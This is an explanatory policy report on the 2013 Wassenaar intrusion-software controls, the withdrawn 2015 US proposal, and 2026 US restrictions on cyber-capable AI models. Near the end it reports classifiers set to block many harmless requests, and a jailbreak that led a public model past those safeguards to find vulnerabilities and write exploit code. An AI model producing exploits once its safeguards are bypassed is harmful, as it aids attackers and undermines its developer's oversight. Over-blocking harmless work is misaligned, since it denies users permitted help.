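# Lessons from the 2015 intrusion software backlash for controlling cyber-capable AI

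## What were the 2013 controls on intrusion software meant to do?

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how can go to foreign countries or persons. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of such items, added entries aimed at the makers of government spyware. The entries relied on a new term, "intrusion software". When the US Commerce Department proposed adding them to American law in May 2015, security researchers and companies objected that the rule would cover their defensive work, and the department withdrew the proposal. The episode is relevant to AI because in 2026 the United States imposed, and China proposed, restrictions on AI models with strong hacking capabilities.

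A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that malware is separate from both, and is what an attacker installs after using an exploit to gain access. Defenders write exploits too, because not every vulnerability is exploitable and the best way to show that one is real is to write a small working exploit, known as a proof of concept. Penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, routinely use exploits.

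AI models reach users in two ways that matter for any export rule. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and users access the model over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves.

### How a dual-use export control works

Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses, or both defensive and offensive ones. *Revising export control lists* (2018) divides any control system into a list of items, a way of controlling their export and a method of enforcement. The list determines only whether the rules apply to an item. Whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on where the item is going, who will receive it and whether an exception applies. Listing an item therefore does not ban its export. The journalist Pete Guest wrote that the 2013 additions require companies to obtain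 licences and exporting states to report transfers to the rest of the group.

A current American example is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls. The rule, issued in November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips, the listed item, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Chips bound for a company headquartered in the United States are exempt if the parties meet certain reporting requirements.

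Software and know-how can leave a country without any shipment, by email, download or telephone call. American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". An engineer in Texas may therefore need a licence to explain a controlled design to a Brazilian colleague in the same office, just as if the colleague were in São Paulo.

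The 2013 controls do not cover published information. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015), which carries the 2013 wording, opens with two general notes that set out exemptions. The note on technology exempts anything "in the public domain", basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. "In the public domain" means available without restrictions on further dissemination, and copyright does not count as such a restriction. The note on software exempts public-domain programs, as well as retail products that are sold from stock without restriction and that users can install without substantial help from the supplier. The retail exemption does not apply to encryption software, but it does apply to intrusion software because the states listed it under computers (Category 4) rather than information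 security.

### From the Wassenaar lists to national law

The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the Cold War body through which 17 Western-aligned states had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. It had 41 members in 2013 and now has 42, including Russia and Ukraine but not China. Its plenary normally meets once a year, usually in December, and decides by consensus, according to its *About Us* page. Most of its work is routine. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that in December 2025 members updated control-list entries on lasers, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment, and removed one on underwater lights that no longer had military significance.

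Agreements among the Wassenaar Arrangement's members have no legal force of their own. Under the founding text in the Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), each state alone decides whether to allow a transfer, and one state's refusal does not oblige any other to refuse a similar sale. Ruohonen and Kimppa stress the contrast with COCOM, whose members could review or veto one another's exports beforehand. Because Wassenaar members have this discretion, the same sentence in the control list can become quite different law in different countries.

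It can also take effect at very different times, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) shows. The European Union copies the lists into a regulation that binds all its member states directly, but it did not enact changes from 2010 until April 2012. South Africa's law pointed to the 2010 lists, so later additions had no effect there until someone changed the reference. Israel has never joined, but its statute refers to the lists as periodically updated, so new entries bind Israeli exporters at once. The European lag has since shortened somewhat. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (September 2026) reported that the Commission had brought the EU list into line with decisions from 2025.

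In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amends its own Commerce Control List, usually as a routine matter. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) put the December 2012 changes into force as a final rule about six months after the plenary. For the 2013 entries on intrusion software, BIS took more than seventeen months to publish *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), which was only a proposal with a request for comments.

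### Why Britain and France asked for the new entries

After the Arab revolutions of 2011, archives of the fallen governments revealed that Western companies had been selling them censorship and surveillance technology. Anderson (2015), *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, describes these sales in a joint filing by the computer scientist Collin Anderson and five organisations including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Britain and France, the two governments that later asked for controls, each had a case at home. The press reported in 2011 that a British firm had offered spying software to the Egyptian regime, and in 2012 French judges opened an inquiry into Amesys, a division of the French company Bull, over alleged sales to Libya under Qaddafi. Documents leaked from the Italian vendor Hacking Team in July 2015 showed that its customers included Bahrain,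 Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan.

Existing export controls were poorly suited to this trade. In 2012 British officials reportedly controlled FinFisher, a spyware suite, because it contained encryption, although objections to its export had little to do with encryption.

France proposed an entry on systems that monitor the traffic of whole networks. It had so many conditions that Privacy International, a campaigning group that had pressed for controls, thought it would miss some of the worst products. Britain's proposal, which became the intrusion software controls, concerned software that takes over individual devices. Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* quotes its working title as "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)". An advanced persistent threat is a well-resourced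 intruder who stays hidden in a system for a long time.

The 2013 controls were probably meant to protect human rights, but that explanation is incomplete. The joint filing calls this purpose clear from the controls' language and the motives of the states that proposed them, and Ruohonen and Kimppa also trace the amendments to human-rights concerns. However, the Arrangement's founding purposes are regional and international security and stability, with no mention of human rights, and its members justified the additions on those security and stability grounds. A Privacy International analysis republished by IFEX, a free-expression network, also cites a *Financial Times* report that Western intelligence agencies feared other states would use network-inspection technology for espionage or to thwart cyber attacks.

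This mixture of purposes affected the wording of the controls. The intrusion software entries describe only technical features and do not mention repression, government customers or surveillance. Licensing officers therefore had to account for the human-rights purpose later, when they looked at the buyer.

### The definition, part by part

To count as intrusion software under the 2013 wording, a program must meet two requirements together. (The states revised the controls in 2017, and the United States issued its own version in 2021.)

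One requirement is that the program be "specially designed or modified" either to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures on a computer or network-capable device, a category that includes phones and smart meters. Monitoring tools are products such as antivirus software, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Protective countermeasures are techniques that keep code running safely, and the list gives three examples. Data Execution Prevention stops a processor from running instructions stored in areas of memory meant for data. Address Space Layout Randomisation shuffles the positions of a program's parts in memory so that an attacker cannot predict them. Sandboxing confines a program so that a compromise does not spread.

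The other requirement is that the program must extract data from the device, modify data on it, or change the normal execution path of a program so that instructions from outside can run.

A backup program extracts data but is not intrusion software, because it does not hide. A program that slips past antivirus software and sends a victim's passwords to a stranger clearly is. A researcher's proof of concept may break out of a browser's sandbox and run a harmless command to show that a flaw is real. It also meets both requirements as written, because neither depends on permission or harm.

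The drafters excluded some products from the definition of intrusion software by name. They excluded hypervisors (programs that run virtual machines), debuggers (which let a programmer halt another program and inspect it) and tools for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). They also excluded digital rights management software and programs that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover a device. The list of exclusions does not include penetration-testing tools.

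Most neighbouring entries in Category 4 are very different. The one on digital computers sets a threshold, a peak performance above 8.0 "Weighted TeraFLOPS", and gives two pages of formulas that an exporter can use to calculate whether a machine exceeds it. For intrusion software, the exporter has to judge what a program was designed to do, which depends heavily on the meaning of "specially designed". In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a March 2015 paper for the digital-rights group Access, Anderson interprets the phrase as limiting control to items whose development gave them properties "peculiarly responsible" for meeting the description, so incidental usefulness is not enough. Anderson calls this a defined term, but the list puts its defined terms in quotation marks and "specially designed" has none, so each state has considerable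 room to interpret it.

### What the states actually listed

Having defined intrusion software, the states did not list it. They listed things that stand in a certain relation to it:

- Entry 4.A.5 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
- Entry 4.D.4 covers software that does any of the same jobs.
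- Entry 4.E.1.c covers technology for the "development" of intrusion software.

Anderson used the FinFisher catalogue to show how the controls apply in practice. Suppose a security service wants to read the messages on a dissident's phone. The implant on the phone, FinSpy, hides from security tools and copies data out. It meets the definition of intrusion software, but no entry covers it. An officer at headquarters uses a console called FinSpy Agent to list the infected devices, view the data they have sent back and configure new copies of the implant. Entry 4.D.4 covers this console, the FinSpy Master server that collects the data, and the relays that disguise where the data goes. Entry 4.A.5 covers FinFly ISP, a device installed inside an internet provider that inserts FinSpy into files as the target downloads them. The controls divide Hacking Team's product in the same way, covering its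 console and server but not its implant.

The program on the infected device is the only part of the product that the controls leave out, even though FinFisher charged customers at least €1,170 for each device they infected. Antivirus companies and researchers constantly send malware samples to each other across borders, and a control on the program itself would have required these defenders to get licences. Controlling the console, FinSpy Agent, does not create this problem because nobody uses it to defend a network.

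The vendor's business also depends on the rest of the system. In 2010 FinFisher's maker and a partner company, Dreamlab, agreed to install FinFly ISP in Oman. The contract included 45 billable days of network analysis, installation and training, plus maintenance visits and a year of updates. Just Security describes the 2013 changes as an attempt to separate surveillance software, which requires a lot of human time and extensive supporting systems, from mere exploits. A product that needs this much attention from its seller is a fairly good target for licensing, because the seller stays in touch with the customer long after the sale and can hardly claim not to know who the customer is.

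The general note on software narrows the controls further, but it has drawbacks. BlackShades, a spyware kit sold openly for $40, is exempt as a retail product, although Anderson reports that state-affiliated attackers had used it against dissidents. Metasploit, an open-source penetration-testing tool, is exempt because it is public. Some vendors of commercial testing tools sell only to vetted security professionals to prevent misuse. Their tools may not be exempt, because they are arguably not sold "without restriction", as the retail clause requires.

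Entry 4.E.1.c lacks the protection that the two-level structure gives to software. It covers know-how for intrusion software itself, so the know-how for building an implant is controlled although the implant is not. The list defines "development" as all stages before serial production, including design research and the testing of prototypes. If a proof of concept can be intrusion software, then an unpublished explanation of how to write one may count as controlled technology. Anderson argued that this reading went against the intended scope, that vulnerability research was a distinct activity, and that authorities should not stretch the entry to cover exploits. That argument concerns how officials should read the entry, but the entry's wording does not rule out the broader reading.

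Anderson also concluded that user training and after-sales support would not be controlled, because 4.E.1.c mentions only development. That seems hasty, because 4.E.1.a, a general entry in the same category, covers technology for the development, production or use of any equipment or software listed in that category. Since 2013, the list has included the consoles and servers.

Within days of the December 2013 plenary, Privacy International, an advocate of the controls, welcomed the additions. In the same analysis, it warned that the definitions of intrusion software were too broad and, without clarifying statements, could cover more products than anyone intended.

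## Why did the 2015 US proposal reach ordinary security work, and why was it withdrawn?

On 20 May 2015 BIS published its version of the intrusion software controls and gave the public until 20 July to comment. Export Law Blog, a legal blog on trade controls, had guessed that the rule was late because BIS was struggling with the breadth of the Wassenaar definition. But BIS adopted the definition without clarifying its scope, so the blog then attributed the delay to housekeeping. BIS had already been warned about the definition's breadth and its likely effect on security research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015) recalled signing a submission on both points by Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, when BIS took comments in 2014.

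### What BIS proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security copied the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software and the entries based on it. It grouped these with the French entry on network monitoring under the new name "cybersecurity items". The network entry covered only products with all five listed capabilities, and most of the argument that followed was about intrusion software.

The proposal would have required exporters to get a licence for every destination except Canada. US export law often provides exceptions that let exporters ship without applying for a licence each time, but BIS proposed to rule out almost all of them, including those for encryption products and mass-market software. Only parts of an exception called GOV, for exports to the US government or on its behalf, would have remained. A company in Texas would have needed a licence to sell a penetration-testing product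 to a bank in London.

BIS also said it would look favourably on applications to export to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and to "foreign commercial partners" in a list of friendly countries. A foreign commercial partner had to be a private organisation that had a contract with the American company and a business need for that company's proprietary information. BIS would judge other applications case by case, and the observance of human rights was one of the interests it said it would weigh.

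The proposal was much stricter on items that "have or support rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". These would have faced a "policy of presumptive denial", meaning BIS would start by assuming it should refuse a license. Lawyers writing on JD Supra, a legal news site, explained that rootkits let users place programs in software without detection and that zero-day exploits target unknown vulnerabilities. BIS defined neither term. Applicants would have had to describe how their product precluded such functions or declare that it had them, and BIS could have asked to see the relevant source code.

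BIS estimated that the standard application form would take 58 minutes to complete, but it also wrote that "the impact of this rule is unknown to BIS". It thought most of the affected products were already controlled because they contained encryption. However, most encryption products could be exported under a licence exception, which the proposal would have removed for cybersecurity items. BIS expected to compensate by issuing broad licences, but the proposed regulation did not commit it to doing so.

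EFF singled out two sentences in the preamble. BIS wrote in one that the controlled systems and software "include network penetration testing products", and in the other that the controlled technology "includes proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". Neither phrase appears in the Wassenaar entries.

### Where the proposal went beyond Wassenaar and Britain

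EFF argued that BIS had gone much further than the Wassenaar text and the British rules, though some of EFF's examples support this claim better than others.

The US proposal departed most clearly from Wassenaar by removing the exemption for retail products in Wassenaar's general note on software. British officials had counted on that note. They told Privacy International that almost all software for penetration testers was exempt because it was open source or sold without restriction, according to Privacy International's July 2015 comment to BIS (Privacy International, 2018). BIS kept the exemption for public software but removed the retail one to match its treatment of encryption. Anderson and the five organisations in the joint filing replied that encryption is incidental to commercial testing tools such as CANVAS and Core Impact, and that some suites for writing exploits may not contain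 any. They added that many of the products the controls targeted came from companies outside the United States, so a stricter American rule would burden American companies without doing more for human rights.

Presumptive denial was another American addition, and so was the effect of the deemed-export rule.

EFF was wrong on two other points. It claimed that BIS had dropped the general note on technology along with the one on software. BIS later confirmed in a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) that the technology note applied, and EFF welcomed the clarification. EFF had also written that a plain reading of the proposal seemed to control exploits and intrusion software themselves. The BIS entries have the same two-level structure as the Wassenaar ones and leave those programs out.

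The sentence on proprietary research is harder to classify. The wording of entry 4.E.1.c had always allowed a broad reading, and BIS adopted that reading in print. Britain read nearly identical text much more narrowly. Privacy International understood from its correspondence with British licensing officials that the entries were not primarily intended to restrict exploits, vulnerability research, training or commercial penetration-testing tools.

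Britain interpreted the controls more favorably to researchers, but they were still uncertain. EFF's *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2015) describes a University of Northumbria student whose ethics board censored a dissertation because it might fall within the Wassenaar definitions. EFF did not think the controls required the censorship.

### How the wording covered defensive work

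The definition of intrusion software describes a technique that defenders also use. In a comment on the proposal, Bratus (2015) concluded that the definition captures every traditional proof of concept on Windows and Linux, even one that only makes the vulnerable program open the Windows Calculator. This slightly overstates the definition's reach, because an exploit must also evade monitoring or defeat a protection to qualify. But an exploit that could not get past modern protections would do little to prove that a vulnerability can be exploited in practice.

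BIS did not propose to control the exploits themselves, so the definition alone would have done little damage. The trouble came from the entries for tools "specially designed" to generate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. BIS wrote in the FAQ that it knew of no defensive products, other than penetration-testing tools, that these entries would catch, and it invited examples. Bratus supplied several:

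- Malware sandboxes are isolated environments in which analysts run captured malware and communicate with it to learn how it behaves. Most antivirus engines contain one.
- Automatic exploit generators find flaws in a program and write working exploits for them, so that its maker can tell which flaws existing protections do not already block.
- Some recovery tools for victims of ransomware work by exploiting the ransomware. Cisco had recently released one for a strain called TeslaCrypt. The tool would itself count as intrusion software, so the rule would cover software specially designed to deliver it.
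- Security courses and competitions give students deliberately vulnerable programs to attack, and need systems that handle the resulting exploits.

The sandbox is the most convincing of these. The phrase "specially designed" does not protect it, because handling malware is its whole purpose.

Anderson's joint filing identified a similar gap in the definition's list of exclusions. The list says that debuggers are not intrusion software, but few people would have thought they were. The risk was that BIS would class a debugger as a tool for *generating* intrusion software, because the exclusions do not apply to such tools. BIS had said that general-purpose development tools would not be controlled, but Immunity Debugger might not have qualified, since its makers advertised it as a "powerful new way to write exploits".

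#### The price tag

BIS tried to distinguish vulnerability research from the exploit trade by its purpose. Randy Wheeler, who directed the BIS division responsible for information technology, said on a public conference call that vulnerability research was generally not controlled, but that software used to help develop zero-day exploits for sale would be. EFF replied that "the existence of a price tag" is the only difference between an academic proof of concept and a zero-day exploit for sale, and that researchers use the same tools for both.

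Hacking Team's emails, leaked in July 2015, provided some evidence for this. They included correspondence with VUPEN and Netragard, two companies that dealt in exploits. According to Anderson's joint filing, the information these brokers sent Hacking Team about their products was not substantially different from what researchers disclose when they report a critical vulnerability. In both cases the recipient gets a description of the flaw and working code. The two differ in the contract and the buyer, which the proposed entries did not mention.

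BIS also offered a technical dividing line, explaining in its FAQ that the controlled technology included data for making an exploit that can "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures". A spyware company needs reliability and a rough demonstration can do without it, but Bratus pointed out that software makers care about reliability too. They give low priority to a flaw that existing protections already block, so the research most valuable to them is the research BIS had described. The joint filing cites Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software. When it became public, nobody was sure whether an attacker could use it to steal a server's private keys. The internet company Cloudflare issued an open challenge, and researchers and companies worked out more reliable ways to exploit the flaw. That work would have been exempt because it was public, but the same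 question comes up all the time in work that isn't public.

The presumption against zero-day capabilities made things worse for testing tools. BIS wrote in the FAQ that it would presume products with such capabilities to be "offensive by design", and that it expected few applications for them, if any. But researchers often disclose a vulnerability by releasing a module for a penetration-testing framework, and brokers package their exploits as modules too. A framework that accepts new modules will therefore run a zero-day exploit if someone writes one, and its maker may be unable to prevent this. The term "rootkit" was also a problem, because Bratus noted that antivirus products, including Kaspersky's, had used rootkit techniques, since a security program also has to intercept what other programs are doing.

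#### Know-how and conversation

The technology entry was the most intrusive part of the proposal because it applied to what researchers tell each other. BIS seems to have assumed that they exchange samples of malware, which it had deliberately left uncontrolled. Bratus called this assumption factually wrong. Researchers also explain to each other why an attack works and how to find others like it, because they need that understanding to defend against a whole class of attacks. The same explanation enables a reader to write new exploits.

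Published explanations and "fundamental research" were exempt, but universities could still need licences for some of their work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs* on deemed exports define fundamental research as work whose results are ordinarily published and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary restrictions. Bratus's group had to sign non-disclosure agreements to study the security of "smart grid" devices, which are used in electricity networks. Such an agreement could take the work outside the exemption. Explaining the work to a foreign national could then need a licence, and many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign nationals. Paid training at security conferences had a similar problem, because it goes into far more detail than the public talks and the trainers typically do not release their materials.

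#### Why the FAQ did not help

BIS answered many questions clearly, but some of its answers were hard to reconcile. It said that a researcher could send a proof of concept to a software maker without a licence, but also that it would control information on how to prepare an exploit for delivery. EFF could not see how anyone would send a working proof of concept without including some of that information. BIS also said that individual exploits were not controlled but that an exploit toolkit might be. Bratus observed that a toolkit may be just a collection of exploits with a few simple scripts.

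The presumption against zero-day capabilities was a policy for deciding licence applications, so it did not conflict with BIS's statement that information about the causes of a vulnerability needed no licence. Bratus was therefore wrong to allege that the two were also in contradiction.

Even a perfect FAQ would have had limited value. Privacy International told BIS that FAQs and telephone calls were not authoritative enough, and that the protections had to be in the regulation. Violations of export control law can carry criminal penalties, so researchers would have had good reason to want more than an informal assurance.

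### One flaw, two researchers and a foreign vendor

Suppose an American researcher in Boston shares an office with a German colleague on a temporary visa. They find a previously unknown flaw in a Japanese company's router. The company intends to fix it but wants the details kept confidential. Under the BIS proposal, the two researchers could have looked for the flaw, analysed the router's code and discussed the cause without a licence. They could also have written an exploit and sent it to each other or to Japan, because BIS did not propose to control exploits.

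Under the 2015 proposal, an American researcher would have needed a licence to explain to a German colleague in the United States, in confidence, how to make an exploit work reliably despite a router's protections. The explanation would have counted as technology for developing intrusion software. Under the deemed-export rules, sharing such technology with a foreign colleague requires a licence if sending it to the colleague's home country would require one, as it would have for Germany. The American would not have needed a licence to tell a Canadian, or a German with a green card. The German could also have explained the technique to the American without a licence, because that would not have been an export.

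The researchers then write to the Japanese company. Which of them sends the email doesn't matter, because the information leaves the United States either way. BIS addressed almost exactly this case in the FAQ, saying that the researcher could disclose the vulnerability and the exploit code freely, but that accompanying information on how to develop the exploit "may be" controlled. If the researchers applied for a licence, the company would probably not count as a foreign commercial partner, since it has no contract with them. They might even face the presumption of denial, because the flaw is a zero-day and the presumption applied to all cybersecurity items, including technology. This was possible but not likely, since BIS described the presumption in the FAQ as a rule about delivery tools.

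| What the American shares, without publishing it | With the German colleague in Boston | With the Japanese company |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the flaw and its cause | No licence | No licence |
| Exploit code | No licence | No licence |
| Explanation of how to build a reliable exploit | Licence | Licence probably needed |
| Proprietary penetration-testing tool | Licence for its source code | Licence, with presumed refusal if the tool supports zero-day exploits |

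BIS confirmed that the proposal had no exception for transfers within a company. Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies, gave Bratus the example of an administrator at a foreign subsidiary who wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. The American headquarters has a copy of CANVAS, but it would have to either get a licence to send the tool or run it from the United States, which would probably mean relaxing some of the network's security controls.

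The researchers could have avoided these questions by publishing everything they knew, since BIS stressed that publication needed no permission. But that would have told every attacker about the flaw before the Japanese company could fix it. Someone selling a zero-day exploit to a foreign intelligence service, however, could have sent the bare code without a licence, because BIS stated that the rule placed no requirements on exporting such exploits. Sellers usually include a written explanation, which the technology entry might have covered. But Anderson and others pointed out in a joint filing that a skilled buyer can work out the technique from the code and replace a harmless payload with a damaging one. The proposal was strictest about the explanation, which attackers can often do without but defenders need to fix the whole problem.

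### What the government meant to do

BIS did not set out to regulate vulnerability research. Besides Wheeler's statement, it published an FAQ listing many activities that would stay uncontrolled, including scanning for flaws, testing a program with unusual inputs and taking finished software apart to see how it works. It added that the entry covered only technology "peculiarly responsible" for meeting the definition. Even Privacy International, which wanted the proposal changed, believed that many of the activities people were worried about might fall outside it.

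The government could also point out that it sought public comment before acting, even though rules of this type are exempt from the usual American requirement to do so because they concern foreign affairs. Van Diepen (2016), testifying for the State Department, called the consultation an "uncommon step" and said that Wassenaar controls usually go straight into a final rule. BIS asked the public, among other things, whether the proposal would harm "legitimate vulnerability research", which suggests that it cared about the answer.

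Some of the fears had little basis in the proposal's text. The proposal would not have stopped anyone from looking for software flaws, sending malware samples abroad, presenting research at an open conference or modifying their own phone. Free tools such as Metasploit would have stayed exempt.

The fears about commercial testing tools were well founded. BIS had written in the preamble that the entries included network penetration-testing products, although EFF's July comment said BIS clearly did not intend to control penetration-testing frameworks. The text also justified worries about unpublished know-how, foreign colleagues and overseas subsidiaries. In those areas BIS was relying on licensing officers to be lenient, but researchers would still have had to recognise that they needed a licence and apply for one. The joint filing noted that many of the people affected had never dealt with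 export controls and might lack the resources to handle the process.

### The backlash and the withdrawal

The FAQ prompted further objections, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update*. By the deadline BIS had received 264 public comments, which "overwhelmingly opposed" the rule, according to the House Oversight Committee. Threatpost's *Unusual Re-Do of US Wassenaar Rules Applauded* put the opposition at more than 300 companies and individual researchers. Both figures may be right, since several parties could sign one comment, as Anderson and the five organisations did.

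Large companies were prominent among the objectors. Symantec wrote that the rule would "severely damage legitimate vulnerability research and security testing worldwide", and The Washington Times (2015) named Google and Facebook among dozens of other opponents. Cisco warned BIS of "significant unintended consequences", according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*. These companies had a commercial interest in selling their products without licences, but academics and civil-liberties groups with nothing to sell made the same complaints. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Uncertain Fate of Cybersecurity Export Rule Following Congressional Inquiry*, commenters objected that licensing would impede sharing information with foreign nationals and between affiliated companies. They also feared it would harm "bug bounty" programmes, in which companies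 pay outsiders to report flaws.

EFF also objected on constitutional grounds. It argued that requiring a licence to share knowledge was a prior restraint on speech, and that a rule with criminal penalties must be clear to a person of ordinary intelligence. EFF considered BIS's need to publish 32 explanations good evidence that the proposed rule was unclear.

A few members of Congress also objected, with arguments that were not always accurate. Senator Charles Schumer of New York complained that "a new federal rule" was forcing companies and power utilities to fight cyberattacks "with one hand tied behind their backs". The rule was still only a proposal, and an American utility that tested its own network in the United States with American staff would not have been exporting anything.

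Perhaps the most telling opposition came from groups that had wanted export controls on spyware. When the proposal appeared, Privacy International wrote in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the language lacked "strong and clear protections" for research. Human Rights Watch signed the joint filing. Both submissions supported the purpose of the controls and asked BIS to publish a revised proposal for another round of comments. BIS therefore had hardly anyone to defend the text as written.

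On 29 July, nine days after the comment period closed, the Commerce Department agreed to rewrite the proposal. A spokesman told Reuters that there would be a second version and that "you can infer from that that the first one will be withdrawn". *Commerce to rewrite anti-hacking export rules* (Bennett, 2015) quoted Deputy Commerce Secretary Bruce Andrews as saying that the department would try to respond to the comments and "give people another opportunity to comment". Threatpost called the rewrite expected, though unusual.

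The commenters disagreed about what a second version could achieve. Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary who had signed the proposal, told Congress in January 2016 that "virtually all" of the comments were negative, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. He said some commenters thought no country could implement the Wassenaar control without significant harm to cybersecurity, while others recommended specific ways to reduce the harm. Anderson and the five organisations believed that BIS could solve the problems they had identified within the existing Wassenaar language, mainly by restoring the retail exemption and confining the technology entry to government, military and law-enforcement uses. EFF had signed that filing but also urged BIS to get the definitions changed at Wassenaar before trying again. BIS could restore the exemption itself,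 but changing the definitions required consensus among 41 states.

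## What restrictions on cyber-capable AI have been imposed or proposed?

BIS withdrew its 2015 proposal before it took effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted much faster, restricting two AI models through a private letter that applied from the same evening. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary review of new models with strong hacking capabilities. China's proposal, which followed in October, looks more like the 2015 American one because the government published it and asked for comments.

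### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for public release. It let only a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government test it, under its Project Glasswing programme. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the executive order to this announcement.

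The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The threshold therefore depends on what a model can do, whereas BIS proposed in 2015 to control tools based on what their makers designed them to do.

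By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to any other trusted partner, although HSF Kramer describes this as a review before public release.

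The order also treats these models as tools for defence. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.

Under the order, nothing in the section on model review may "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, had secured this language because he feared that licensing would favour the biggest laboratories. An essay in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a supporting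 statute, and the order invoked none.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared covered models to the dual-use sensors, lasers and avionics listed under the Wassenaar Arrangement. It warned that a voluntary review would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had trained it to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparently harmful cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set these classifiers to block many harmless requests as well.

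Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pause the release. Sacks, who had by then left the White House, said officials had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

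Officials gave different accounts of what would end the restriction. According to Sacks, Anthropic could have avoided it by repairing its safeguards. The official who spoke to Axios described a condition that Anthropic could do little about, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and HSF Kramer reports that it had 90 minutes to comply. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered the company to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model. A Bloomberg report in News Times (2026) adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

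The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Only American citizens and lawful permanent residents were exempt, and the requirement applied to every use of the models, not just hacking. The 2015 proposal would have required a licence to explain certain exploit techniques to the German researcher in Boston. Under the 2026 letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the same researcher use Fable 5 even for tasks unrelated to security, such as translating a recipe.

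#### Why everyone lost access

The letter did not restrict American users, but they lost access too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data, presumably so that it could comply with such an order.

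The deemed-export rule worried universities and security companies in 2015 because they would have had to track which colleagues were foreign. An employer can find that out from its own records, but a company that sells access to a model over the internet usually knows only a customer's email address and payment card.

#### How serious the bypass was

Sacks claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

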